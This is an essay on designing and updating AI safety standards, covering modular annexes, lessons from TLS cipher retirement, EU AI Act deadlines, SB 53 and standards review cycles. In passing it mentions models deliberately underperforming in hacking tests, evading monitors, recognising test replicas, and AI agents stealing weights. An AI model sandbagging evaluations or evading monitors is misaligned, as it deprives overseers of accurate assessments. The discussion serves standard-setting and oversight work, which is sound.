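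A rule that covers the ten top-ranked models has no capability threshold that could go out of date, but rank doesn't measure danger. If twenty models can help someone attack a power grid, the rule misses ten of them, and if none can, ten developers still have to comply for no benefit. A company could also fill several places with variants of one model unless the rule counts each developer once. Rankings miss models that outsiders can't test. In Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's unreleased models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. Developers also can't know before training whether a model will rank in the top ten, whereas they can know whether it will exceed a compute threshold.

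Joining criteria with "or" makes a rule harder to avoid, because a developer has to stay below every threshold. Suppose each of three criteria misses 30% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, the three together miss only 2.7%. If they depend on similar benchmarks, they will tend to miss the same models, and the gain will be much smaller. Joining criteria also causes more false alarms. If each criterion wrongly covers 10% of harmless models and their mistakes are independent, the three together wrongly cover about 27%.

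The choice between "or" and "and" also determines what happens when one criterion becomes obsolete. If no new model exceeds the compute threshold, a rule that joins its criteria with "or" can still cover new models through the other criteria, while a rule that uses "and" covers no new models. The EU's arrangement is close to an "or", since the Commission can designate models below 10^25. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together, including capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Developers would find it harder to manipulate all of these than perplexity alone, but the committee would have more measures to keep up to date.

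A different weakness is that developers can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident. Hidden test items address this, as does the exclusive data that Kelley reported for NIST's AI Technology Evaluation. A standard could specify that the hacking test be run on a platform like this and require new tasks for each round. The tasks could then change without any change to the standard's text.

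When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, so faults like those in MMLU could go unnoticed for longer. Secret tasks can also leak when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer may be able to read everything the tester sends. The tester can reduce that risk by running the model on separate machines and never reusing a task that a developer could have seen.

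New tasks also make scores harder to compare between rounds. Suppose the best model solves 20 of the 40 tasks in spring, and a newer one solves 20 of a different 40 in autumn. The models may be equally capable, or the autumn tasks may be harder. The tester can find out by running the spring model on the autumn tasks. If the spring model solves only 14, the autumn tasks are harder and the newer model is better. A pass mark of 20 would then have to be lowered in autumn to represent the same level of capability. This comparison works only if the tester can still run the spring model, so the standard should require developers to keep old versions available for testing after they stop selling them.

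## Separating the lasting core of a standard from the parts that change

If testers replace the forty hacking tasks every six months, a committee can't take each new set through a three-year procedure. It has to write the standard so that the tasks can change while the duties and definitions stay in force. Engineers call this modularity. Separate parts connect through fixed interfaces, so one can change without disturbing the rest.

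### Why separate parts are worth more

Gaynor and Bradner explain the benefit with the example of a redesigned computer whose new processor is slower than the old one but whose new memory is better. If the processor and memory are separate modules, engineers can keep the old processor and still use the new memory. If the two depend on each other's details, engineers have to accept or reject the whole redesign. A committee faces the same choice when a revised standard contains better hacking tasks but a worse definition of "AI agent".

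Gaynor and Bradner take a formula for this benefit from *Design Rules*, Baldwin and Clark's study of the computer industry. By this formula, a system of *j* independent modules is worth √*j* times as much as the same system in one piece, before costs.

The square root comes from the way independent changes add up. Suppose nobody can tell in advance whether a revision will improve a standard, and its effect on the standard's value follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 250. A committee that can reject a bad revision gains about 100 on average, or 0.4 times the standard deviation, because it keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. If the standard is divided into four equally important parts that change independently, the revision of each part has a standard deviation of 125, because the squares of the four deviations add up to the square of the original one.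 The right to reject each revision is worth about 50, so the four together are worth about 200, twice as much as before.

Dividing a standard into separate parts also makes it easier to try several versions of the most important ones. If two teams independently revise the same part and the committee can choose the better version or keep the old one, the expected gain from that part rises from 50 to about 85.

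Dividing a standard costs something too. As a simplification, suppose each part costs a flat 10 to define, test and maintain.

| Number of parts | Value before costs | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 9 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 25 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 36 | 600 | 360 | 240 |

Value grows more slowly than cost, so each further split beyond 25 parts loses money. The best number of parts depends heavily on the assumptions. Gaynor and Bradner point out that somebody also has to test new modules with the whole system. If every pair of parts needs a consistency check that costs 1, the best number falls from 25 to 8, and a standard in 25 parts is worse than no standard.

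The parts also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve in a safety standard. If a new way of stealing model weights requires a new test, the committee can't update its list of threats without also changing the test. The committee gains most by dividing the standard so that a change to one part rarely requires a change to another.

Simcoe (2013), in *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet*, adds that heavily used interfaces are prone to lock-in. Gaynor and Bradner expect an internet protocol to be harder to change when more protocols rely on it. Everything relies on the Internet Protocol, which has hardly changed, while applications are easy to add. Tim Berners-Lee could invent the web without asking anyone to rebuild the underlying network. In an AI standard, the definition of an "attempt" would be such an interface. Every test and reporting form would depend on it, so it deserves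 more of the committee's time than any single task.

Companies may also choose interfaces for their own advantage. Simcoe notes that AT&T, while it had a monopoly on American telephones, long opposed other firms' efforts to sell equipment that attached to its network. Similarly, a company that sells hacking evaluations could propose a reporting format that only its own software can easily produce.

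### How the internet retires a cipher

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, is an example of this separation. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the cipher suites it can use, and the server picks one. A cipher suite is a set of cryptographic algorithms that work together. The browser identifies each suite by a number, and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps a public registry of what the numbers mean. Engineers can therefore add a suite without rewriting the protocol.

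Protocol designers need to separate the lasting core of a standard from its cryptographic algorithms because every algorithm weakens as computers get faster and attacks improve. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, calls the ability to move easily from one algorithm to another "algorithm agility". The guidelines tell designers to use a companion document to list the algorithms that all software must support, so that the IETF can change the list without changing the protocol. They also recommend that IANA never change or remove a registry entry, so that the number assigned to one algorithm can't later refer to another, though IANA can mark an entry as deprecated.

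Wi-Fi began without this flexibility. Its first specification included only one encryption method, WEP, and many other details of the protocol depended on it. When researchers found that WEP was weak, specifying and deploying a replacement took a very large effort.

The IETF had a much easier job with RC4, a cipher that many web servers preferred. Cryptographers had known of weaknesses in it for years, and in 2013 researchers showed that an attacker could recover repeatedly encrypted text given about 67 million sessions, which was close to practical. *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015) dealt with the problem in six pages, while the current text of TLS 1.3 is 137 pages long (RFC Editor, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). Under the 2015 document, browsers and other clients must not offer RC4, servers must not choose it, and a server must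 end the connection if the client offers nothing else. These rules applied to every version of TLS and left the rest of each protocol unchanged.

In *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS*, Salowey and Turner (2025) added a "D" for "discouraged" to the registry and applied it to several RC4 suites, almost eleven years after the ban. They warn that the registry's recommendations may lag behind the latest attacks, so users still have to check for themselves.

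A short document also can't make people change their software. Housley reports that server operators hesitate to switch off weak algorithms because somebody may be unable to connect. The move from the common algorithm SHA-1 to its successor took more than five years, even though engineers wrote the specifications fairly promptly. An AI developer has less reason to delay, because dropping an old hacking test doesn't cut anyone off. But it may still have to wait for customers and auditors to accept the new test.

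Replacing one part of a standard won't fix a flaw in how the parts fit together. TLS originally computed a check on each message before encrypting it. Researchers found attacks on that order of operations, so the IETF had to change the protocol even where the ciphers were strong. An AI standard that treats a low test score as permission to release has a similar flaw. If models deliberately underperform in tests, new tasks alone may not solve the problem, and the committee has to rewrite the requirement itself.

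### Why unused flexibility stops working

TLS had a sensible way to introduce new versions. The client stated the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to answer with the highest version they had in common. But many servers, and some of the equipment between them and their users, were badly programmed and dropped the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. The bug had no effect until a new version appeared, so it could spread unnoticed.

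By the time engineers were designing TLS 1.3, these failures were too common to ignore, so the engineers made the new version look like the old one. Halfrost's *TLS 1.3 Backward Compatibility* explains that a TLS 1.3 client puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the original version field and lists the versions it supports in a separate extension. The old field still exists, but nobody can use it to announce a new version.

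*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) compares this to a joint that has rusted shut. GREASE reserves a set of meaningless values, including 16 for cipher suites, and clients add some of them to the lists they send. A correctly programmed server ignores values it doesn't recognise. A faulty server fails straight away, while its makers can still correct it and before many people depend on it. Clients choose the values at random so that programmers make servers ignore every unfamiliar value, rather than writing an exception for one.

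Thomson and Pauly (2021) conclude more generally, in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, that people can rely on even a well-designed mechanism for change only if they keep using it. Email software receives new header fields all the time and ignores the ones it doesn't recognise, so engineers can still add fields easily. By contrast, the designers of SPF, which checks email senders, stored its data in an existing type of record because a new type would have taken years to become reliable. Thomson and Pauly suggest using a few widely used extension points instead of many specialised ones, and stating clearly which parts of a protocol will never change.

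They are cautious about GREASE itself. It has revealed some faults in TLS, but its value elsewhere is unproven, and it tests only a small part of what a real change requires. It also couldn't have kept the old version field working, because a client that announces a meaningless "highest version" may get a valid reply that doesn't show whether the server will handle the next real version.

An AI committee can go further than GREASE by making small real changes on a schedule. For example, testers could replace at least five of the forty tasks every six months, even if the old ones still work. Developers would then need software that can load new tasks, auditors would need to accept version numbers other than 1.0, and customers would learn not to name a particular version in their contracts. If nothing changes for four years, one of these groups will probably have built something that works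 only with the original forty tasks. The tasks kept in each update also let testers compare old and new scores. The schedule will cost money even when the test needs no repair, but it lets the committee find out early who can't cope with a change.

### How options can weaken security

Being able to choose between versions also lets people choose the weak one. In a downgrade attack, someone who can interfere with a connection tricks two computers into using weaker protection than both support. Benjamin describes how this happened with TLS. When a new feature caused a connection to fail, software would try again with the feature switched off, so an attacker only had to make the first attempt fail.

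Housley recommends protecting the negotiation itself from tampering. That protection relies on an algorithm that will also weaken eventually, so designers have to plan to replace it too. Housley also warns against supporting too many algorithms, because programmers rarely test the ones that hardly anyone uses, so bugs remain in them.

In AI testing, the developer itself may look for the weakest option a standard allows. Suppose a standard accepts any of three hacking tests, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each one. If the developer has to name its test in advance, the model has a 30% chance of getting through. If the developer can run all three and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 66%, assuming the results are independent. The standard should therefore specify which version applies on which date, require developers to report every test they started,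 and forbid them from switching to an older version after a failure. These rules belong in the part of the standard that is hardest to change.

There is still a case for having a spare, and Housley recommends two independent sets of required algorithms where possible, so that a replacement is already in use if one breaks. A committee could likewise require developers to run and pass two different kinds of hacking test, such as solving puzzles and attacking a replica network. If models learn to recognise the replica, the puzzle test remains in force while testers build a new replica.

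### A sample AI safety standard

The hypothetical layout below applies these ideas to a standard on hacking ability. Its time limits are guesses that a committee would need to test.

| Part | What it contains | Who can change it, and by what vote | Time for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Duties, definitions, the reporting form and the rules for choosing versions | National standards bodies, by two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | About three years |
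| Annex A: threat models | Who might misuse or steal a model, and how | The committee, by two-thirds after 60 days of public comment | Six months |
| Annex B: test suites | Tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring | A panel of nine testers, by six votes, after two independent laboratories get matching results | Two months |
| Annex C: safeguards | Protections that developers may rely on, and when outsiders last attacked each one | A panel of seven security specialists, by five votes to add a safeguard or three to suspend one | Six weeks to add, two days to suspend |

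One clause of the core might read: "Before release, the developer shall test the model with the version of Annex B in force on that date, and shall report the version, the tools, the number of attempts and the refusal settings." This wording doesn't depend on how capable models are. Each annex needs its own version number and revision procedure. ISO/IEC 42001 already lists its controls in an annex, but the annex is part of the same document, so the controls aren't necessarily quicker to replace.

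Suppose that on 3 March a researcher publishes a way to bypass a filter listed as accepted in Annex C. Three panel members suspend the filter by 5 March. Developers that rely on it have two weeks to switch to another accepted safeguard or show that their own alternative works. The panel then asks outsiders to attack a repaired version, and by May it either restores the filter or marks it as discouraged, with a public explanation. The entry stays on the list, so an auditor who reads a February report can still see what the developer relied on. None of this requires changes to the core or the other annexes.

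A change to Annex A takes longer because it affects more of the standard. If the committee adds theft by a company's own AI agents to the list of threats, the panels may need new tests and safeguards. The committee could publish the new threat immediately and set a later date for the duties that depend on it, so that the panels have time to prepare.

This design shortens only some of the delay in replacing a bad test. If a panel needs two months instead of the committee's two years, the earlier estimate of *R* drops from 5.5 years to about 3.7, still above the break-even point of 3.3. The certification rules matter as much as the document's layout. If auditors also accept a new annex version without repeating the whole certification, and developers adopt it within six months, *R* falls to about 1.2 years and the committee should fix the test now.

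The standard has only three annexes, compared with 25 parts in the worked example, because its parts depend on each other. A committee could later divide Annex B into separate suites for hacking, weapons and deception if different experts maintain them. If a risk had its own annex but nobody reviewed it, the annex would soon be out of date, and people would forget how to change it.

### Who controls the annexes

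Moving the tasks into an annex also shifts power from national delegations to the nine specialists who choose the tasks. The delegations could spend three years on the core and settle only the easier question of whether to require a test. By choosing harder or easier tasks, the specialists influence which models need extra safeguards, and no national body has to approve their choice. Nine specialists are also easier to lobby than dozens of delegations, and many of the people best qualified to sit on the panel work for AI developers or sell to them.

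This objection is serious, and the design can answer only part of it. The TLS registry does so by requiring more agreement for more important decisions. Salowey and Turner explain that designated experts can approve many new listings after a three-week review, in which they check that a public specification exists. Their approval isn't an endorsement. Marking an entry as recommended or discouraged requires either the IETF's standards process with an expert review or approval from its steering group. A discouraged entry must also include enough information to explain why.

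An AI committee could copy this by letting the panel list a new test quickly but requiring a vote of the full committee before developers have to use it. That would add a few months to the two months in the table. In urgent cases, the panel could make a test compulsory immediately, but the requirement would lapse after six months unless the committee confirmed it. The committee should also publish who employs each panel member, limit the number of seats for people with a financial interest, and hear appeals from anyone affected, including people outside the industry.

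Leaving tasks out of the standard because the committee can't keep them current may be less accountable than it looks, since developers and auditors then decide what counts as adequate testing without any vote. New Zealand's building inspectors were in roughly this position when they relied on product appraisals that drew on manufacturers' claims. A panel that has to publish its votes and reasons is more accountable than that.

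The reply works much better for technical choices, which outsiders can check by running the tasks, than for the political question of how much hacking ability is acceptable. The committee should therefore describe the unacceptable ability in the core, such as taking over a small company's network without expert help, and leave the panel to work out which score corresponds to it. The panel would still have some discretion, which members who wanted a lenient test could use.

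The panel's mistakes would also be harder to notice than those of the IETF's experts. The committee could have people outside the panel run each new version of Annex B on older models whose hacking ability is well documented, and block the version if it passes a model that earlier versions correctly flagged.

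## Tying a standard to law and to legal deadlines

Legislators and regulators usually decide which edition of a standard has legal force and when companies must start complying. The law may therefore still refer to an obsolete edition even if a committee has made the standard easy to update. For example, a panel that can replace the hacking tasks in two months saves little time if a law still names the old ones.

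### One edition or whichever is current

A dated reference names one edition of a standard, such as EN 18286:2026. If the committee publishes a better edition in 2028, the 2026 text keeps its legal force until somebody changes the reference. An undated reference names only the standard, so the current edition always has legal force.

Suppose a committee publishes a new edition of a standard every *T* years and lawmakers need *L* years to adopt each one. The edition with legal force is then *T*/2 + *L* years old on average.

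| How the law takes up a new edition | Average age with an edition every two years | Average age with an edition every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Undated reference | 12 months | 3 months |
| Dated reference, changed after a three-month review | 15 months | 6 months |
| Dated reference, changed by an amendment that takes two years | 36 months | 27 months |

In the last row, the committee works four times as fast and makes the law only a quarter less out of date.

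Undated references let a committee change people's legal duties without anyone else's approval, even though they seem the obvious choice for AI. If the nine testers on the sample standard's panel chose easier tasks, the legal requirement would become weaker the same day. With a dated reference, a public authority approves a text that it has had the chance to read. But this control weakens as the text ages, because officials who approved a test in 2026 and never looked at it again can hardly claim to have decided what developers should do in 2036.

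The EU cites harmonised standards by dated edition. A decision on digital product passports, for example, lists EN 18216:2026 and EN 18219:2026. When new editions replace old ones, the Commission adopts another decision. For medical devices, such a decision also sets transition periods before certain references lapse, according to the certification company DQS's *updated eu harmonised standards under mdr*.

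This causes a problem for a standard with a fixed core and changing annexes. If the core requires developers to use "the version of Annex B in force", the tasks in that annex can change without public approval, even when the reference to the core is dated. For this reason, the Commission has generally wanted harmonised standards to date their own references. A committee that plans to update an annex every six months should therefore get the regulator's agreement before it writes the core.

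A compromise is to let each new edition take effect after a fixed period unless a public authority objects. The EU already does this with the Commission's delegated acts. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Applied to a standard, the same rule would keep *L* between three and six months. But if the authority had no one who could judge a hacking test, every edition would pass by default and the review would provide little control.

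### Workplace rules from the 1960s

American agencies can make a privately written standard binding through incorporation by reference, which means naming the standard in a regulation without printing its text. Federal rules limit incorporation to the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, so later revisions have no legal force until the agency changes its regulation.

Regulations can go on citing outdated standards for decades, as they have at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. The 1970 law that created the agency gave it two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual rulemaking procedure. OSHA did so in 1971 and had a large body of rules almost immediately. Its rule on overhead cranes cited a 1967 design standard, and its rule on forklifts cited one from 1969. Fifty years later, both rules still cited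 those editions, although the standards bodies had revised the standards many times.

The shortcut worked only for adopting the standards. To replace one, OSHA normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and justify the change. Congress's auditors found in 2012 that OSHA had needed more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard. With an *L* of seven, even a standard that its committee revised every year would be seven and a half years old on average. (That average includes new and contentious rules, and OSHA has sometimes updated simple references much faster.)

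OSHA also has ways to handle rules that cite old standards. If an employer instead follows a newer consensus standard that protects workers at least as well, inspectors treat the violation as a technicality and impose no fine. The agency's rule on eye protection accepts any of three editions of the same standard. Both practices would help an AI developer that wants to use a better hacking test than the one in the law.

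They would do nothing about a developer that prefers the old test. A law that cites an outdated crane standard probably does limited harm, because manufacturers tend to build to current designs and buyers want them to. An AI developer has much less reason to give up a hacking test that every model passes.

### How Europe's AI standards fell behind

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company can choose how to show that it complies, but if it follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, an authority that disagrees has to prove that the company does not meet them.

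The European Parliament's research service records two missed deadlines before the first of these standards appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC, having missed that deadline too, adopt measures to speed up the work |
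| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |

The committee began work on the request more than a year before the law had its final text. The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, and adamleonsmith, a newsletter on AI standards, notes that some of them had no established practice to write down. EN 18286 received its citation about 41 months after the request, 18 months after the first deadline. Yet the Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The original deadline of 23 months was probably unrealistic from the start, even for a committee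 that had existed since 2021.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the October 2025 measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could still comment, and national members would still vote in the public enquiry. But if the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote, publish the text, and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

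National members had good reason to dislike this. Normally, a member that reports a flaw during the enquiry can vote against the final text if nobody corrects it. Under the October measures, an uncorrected flaw stays in the published standard. Dated references make this worse. Suppose a member points out that a test for biased hiring software misses applicants who write in a second language. If the Commission cites the standard anyway, companies that run the faulty test get the presumption of conformity until the committee finishes a corrected edition and the Commission reviews and cites it. The Commission can refuse to cite a flawed standard, but refusing is hard when a legal deadline is close and no other standard exists.

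In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, so the process included at least one group from outside industry. Digital Policy Alert records that Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited the standard. A company that fully followed the standard in August would not yet have had the presumption of conformity, because the citation came later.

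The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how it reviews AI standards, how transparent the process is and who gets to take part. The Commission replied that it assesses each finished standard before citing it. This gives it real control, but only at the end, when it can do little except accept or reject what others have written. On 27 November, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to secure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

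### A date that waits for standards

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. By late 2025 there was no standard to follow. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start to the availability of standards "or other support tools". DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* explains that the duties would have begun 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate support. Without that confirmation, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

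This link would have let companies save money by prolonging the committee's work. Suppose a company sells hiring software and saves €1 million for each month it doesn't have to comply. The Commission is on course to confirm on 1 January 2027 that support is adequate, so the duties will start on 1 July. If the company's experts can keep the committee arguing for three more months, the duties will start in October and the company will save €3 million.

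The link rewards delay, but the final date limits how much the company can gain. If confirmation slips past the start of June 2027, the duties begin on 2 December whatever the committee does, so obstruction is worth about €5 million at most. The company also couldn't be sure that blocking a standard would work, because the Commission might decide that guidelines were enough support. And a competitor that already complied would want the standard finished quickly, since that would bring forward everyone else's costs.

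### A date that doesn't

The Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional start, as Mondaq reported during the negotiations. Ireland told the Council of the EU in February 2026 that a fixed timetable was essential for legal certainty, and a parliamentary committee gave a similar reason, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the June vote as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining.

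The amendment kept the Commission's two final dates but dropped the condition, so no binding link to standards remains. Under the preamble, the Commission should have support measures ready "in due time", but a preamble explains a law and doesn't create duties. The duties for hiring software will therefore start on 2 December 2027 even if no further standard is ready. They can't start earlier, even if every standard is ready by next spring. Legislators made the timing certain by giving everyone the latest date the Commission had offered.

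With a fixed date, the hiring company gains nothing directly by slowing the committee down. It would still have to comply in December 2027, and complying without a standard would cost more. If the extra cost is €2 million, the company should want the committee to finish. For example, nearly all makers of connected devices had to plan for expensive outside assessors until the EU harmonised a cybersecurity standard for radio equipment in 2025, according to adamleonsmith.

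That reasoning assumes the date won't change. Let *x* be the probability that a missing standard leads legislators to postpone the duties by another year. Obstruction then saves the company €12 million with probability *x* and costs it €2 million otherwise, so it pays off on average when 12*x* > 2(1 − *x*), that is, when *x* is above one in seven.

The original date was fixed too, but the European Union has already postponed it by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products, giving delayed standards as one reason. Most member states were also behind on enforcement. In March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had fully designated the authorities that would enforce the law, according to DQS. The amendment wasn't published in the Official Journal until 24 July, nine days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started. A company that had spent money to be ready in August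 therefore did worse than a competitor that had waited. Either could now reasonably put *x* well above one in seven.

A fixed date gives companies better incentives only if they believe it will hold, and the EU has made its own dates harder to believe. A date that moves by a known rule may be more credible than a fixed date that legislators change in a hurry.

The amendment also gives companies a reason to release products early. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and selling a single unit before that date exempts every later copy of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could put a barely finished version on sale in November 2027 to qualify. Most AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long. A worse outcome would be a company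 keeping an old model because replacing it with a safer one would count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once.

### When no standard arrives

A legislator can discourage obstruction by having a fallback rule ready. Under the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver a text that doesn't meet the request. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would under a harmonised standard, while those that use another method must show that it works at least as well. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission repeals the overlapping specifications.

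In principle, this gives the hiring company a good reason not to block the standard, because its experts may end up with a rule on which they had no vote. But the Commission can act only if it doesn't expect a citation within a reasonable time, so a committee that always seems a few months from finishing can keep it from acting. The Commission also has to find people to write the specifications, and they may face the same technical problems as the committee. The Commission had no specifications ready for the high-risk duties by the summer of 2026, and the amendment lists their absence among the reasons for the postponement.

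*Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends that harmonised standards remain the main route and that the Commission adopt common specifications only in well-defined, exceptional cases, with safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy when it drafts them. The concern is fair, since officials could write a rule quickly and hear from few of the people it affects. But a committee of member states' representatives can block common specifications by a qualified majority. Governments have no such vote on the text of a standard, because the national members of the organisations that write standards are standards bodies.

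The fallback in an AI safety law would be more convincing if it had its own deadline. If the duties start in December 2027, for example, the law could require the Commission to publish draft specifications by March 2027 and adopt them in September for any requirement that still has no cited standard. Companies would see the alternative while they could still finish the standard, and nobody would need to postpone the duties for lack of a standard.

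In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new general law on European standardisation. According to EUbusiness, it would set clearer deadlines, define when common specifications may be used in place of standards, and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside organisations. The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

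Four years would be a large improvement for cement, whose European standard has been under revision for over a decade, but it is far too long for a set of hacking tasks. The proposal would also let companies use interim documents to support their claim of conformity while the full standard is being prepared, which matters more for AI. Developers would have something to follow sooner, but a trial text would gain legal force, and provisional documents tend to become permanent that way. Each interim document should therefore lose that force on a stated date.

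The other part concerns access to standards, which standards bodies have traditionally sold. People could therefore be subject to a rule they had to buy before they could object to it. After rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, the Commission wants free public repositories of standards developed under EU law. Far more people could then notice when a standard is obsolete, though free access wouldn't bring it up to date.

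None of this yet applies to the hacking test, because developers of general-purpose models still have only the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The July amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through an implementing act. That may make the code easier to revise, but developers get less legal protection for following it.

### Letting companies choose and making them publish

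California's SB 53 avoids the choice between dated and undated references by naming no standard. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a committee publishes a good hacking test next year, a developer can adopt it without California amending the law. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

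The drawback is that each developer chooses what to follow. A developer that picks an easy test, describes it honestly and runs it has complied. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the published framework, but it can't fine a company for having a weak one. SB 53 relies on journalists, customers and officials to compare the frameworks and ask why one company uses an older test than the others, which they can do only if the descriptions are specific. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others includes how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

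The law could go out of date in its definitions, including the compute threshold for a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions and report on them every January, which will at least make it awkward for officials to recommend keeping one that is obviously obsolete. The review is a modest safeguard, since only the legislature can act on it, but OSHA's crane rule had nothing like it.

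The federal government took nearly the opposite approach with its voluntary testing framework. Wang reported that the White House finalised the framework in August 2026 without publishing it. Officials can presumably change it at any time, without persuading a legislature or updating a citation. On speed alone, this is probably the best arrangement for a test that new models may make obsolete within a year.

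But outsiders can't tell whether the officials use that freedom. If a secret test stopped distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones, only the government and the companies it tests could notice. Officials could also ease the metrics for a company they favoured or tighten them for one they disliked. And a standards committee can't learn from the results, so two years of federal testing might not lower its *q*.

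It makes sense to keep the tasks themselves hidden, since developers could otherwise train on them. But the government could still publish which abilities it tests, how many attempts a model gets, who decides what a score means and when the test last changed. It could also report, without revealing any tasks, how a few older models with well-documented hacking ability scored on each version of the test. Those scores would show if the test had stopped working.

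## Reviewing, revising and withdrawing a standard

Scores from older models can show that a hacking test has stopped working, but someone must have a duty to check the scores and act on them. Standards bodies create that duty through reviews, in which a committee decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. A review can start on a fixed date or after a particular event. An AI safety standard needs both kinds of review, because each catches faults that the other misses.

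### Reviews by date and by event

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years and its technical specifications at least every three, according to the description it supplied for the OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*. A committee can start a review early. Otherwise, a ballot goes to the national bodies automatically. They report whether people in their country use the standard, whether regulations refer to it and whether the text is still sound. ISO proposes withdrawal if a standard is obsolete or fewer than five countries use it.

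So few bodies replied that in May 2016 ISO made voting compulsory for the countries participating in a committee. ISO still can't make them consult the right people, and it acknowledges that poor consultation can produce wrong answers. A body that asked only AI developers about the forty hacking tasks might hear that everyone uses the test and has no complaints.

Other organisations use similar or longer intervals. CEN's *Review of European Standards* describes a ballot after five years, though CEN follows ISO's decision if the two have published identical standards. The interval is ten years at the engineering association IEEE, and Ziosi and colleagues put the IEC's review period at three to twelve years.

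The review only starts after five years. If the ballot takes 20 weeks, as CEN's does, and the revision takes 41 months, the new edition appears almost nine years after the old one. A fault that appears at a random time between five-year reviews goes unreviewed for two and a half years on average. The earlier estimate of *R* allowed half a year for people to notice that the forty tasks had failed, so relying on scheduled reviews alone would raise *R* from 5.5 years to 7.5.

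A review can start sooner if there is a serious incident, nearly every model passes a test, or a kind of system appears that the committee didn't have in mind. Ziosi and colleagues note in their paper on open problems that experts largely developed ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, before general-purpose models emerged. ISO published it in February 2023, so the automatic review isn't due until 2028. A trigger for new kinds of system would have started a review almost immediately.

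The trigger for an unscheduled review has to be specific, such as models from three developers each solving 36 of a set of forty tasks. Committee members can settle quickly whether that has happened, but they can argue for months about whether there has been "significant technological change". Some faults cause no visible event, so a scheduled review may be the only chance to find them.

### How long standards last

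Baron, Blind and Pohlmann (2011), in *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, tracked 18,476 versions of formal standards for information and communication technology issued between 1990 and 2006. By 2010, standards bodies had withdrawn 11,047 of them, or 60%. The withdrawn versions had lasted 3.5 years on average.

That average is too low to use as a forecast because it leaves out the versions still in force. Suppose half of all versions last 3 years and the other half last 12. After ten years, only the first half would have been withdrawn, so the average for withdrawn versions would be 3 years, although the true average is 7.5.

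Survival rates avoid this problem, and they differ greatly between organisations. Fewer than half of the versions from JTC 1, the ISO and IEC committee that includes SC 42, stayed in force for more than three years, compared with well over 90% of versions of the International Telecommunication Union's telecommunications standards. Many JTC 1 committees evidently don't wait for the five-year ballot, which is encouraging for AI.

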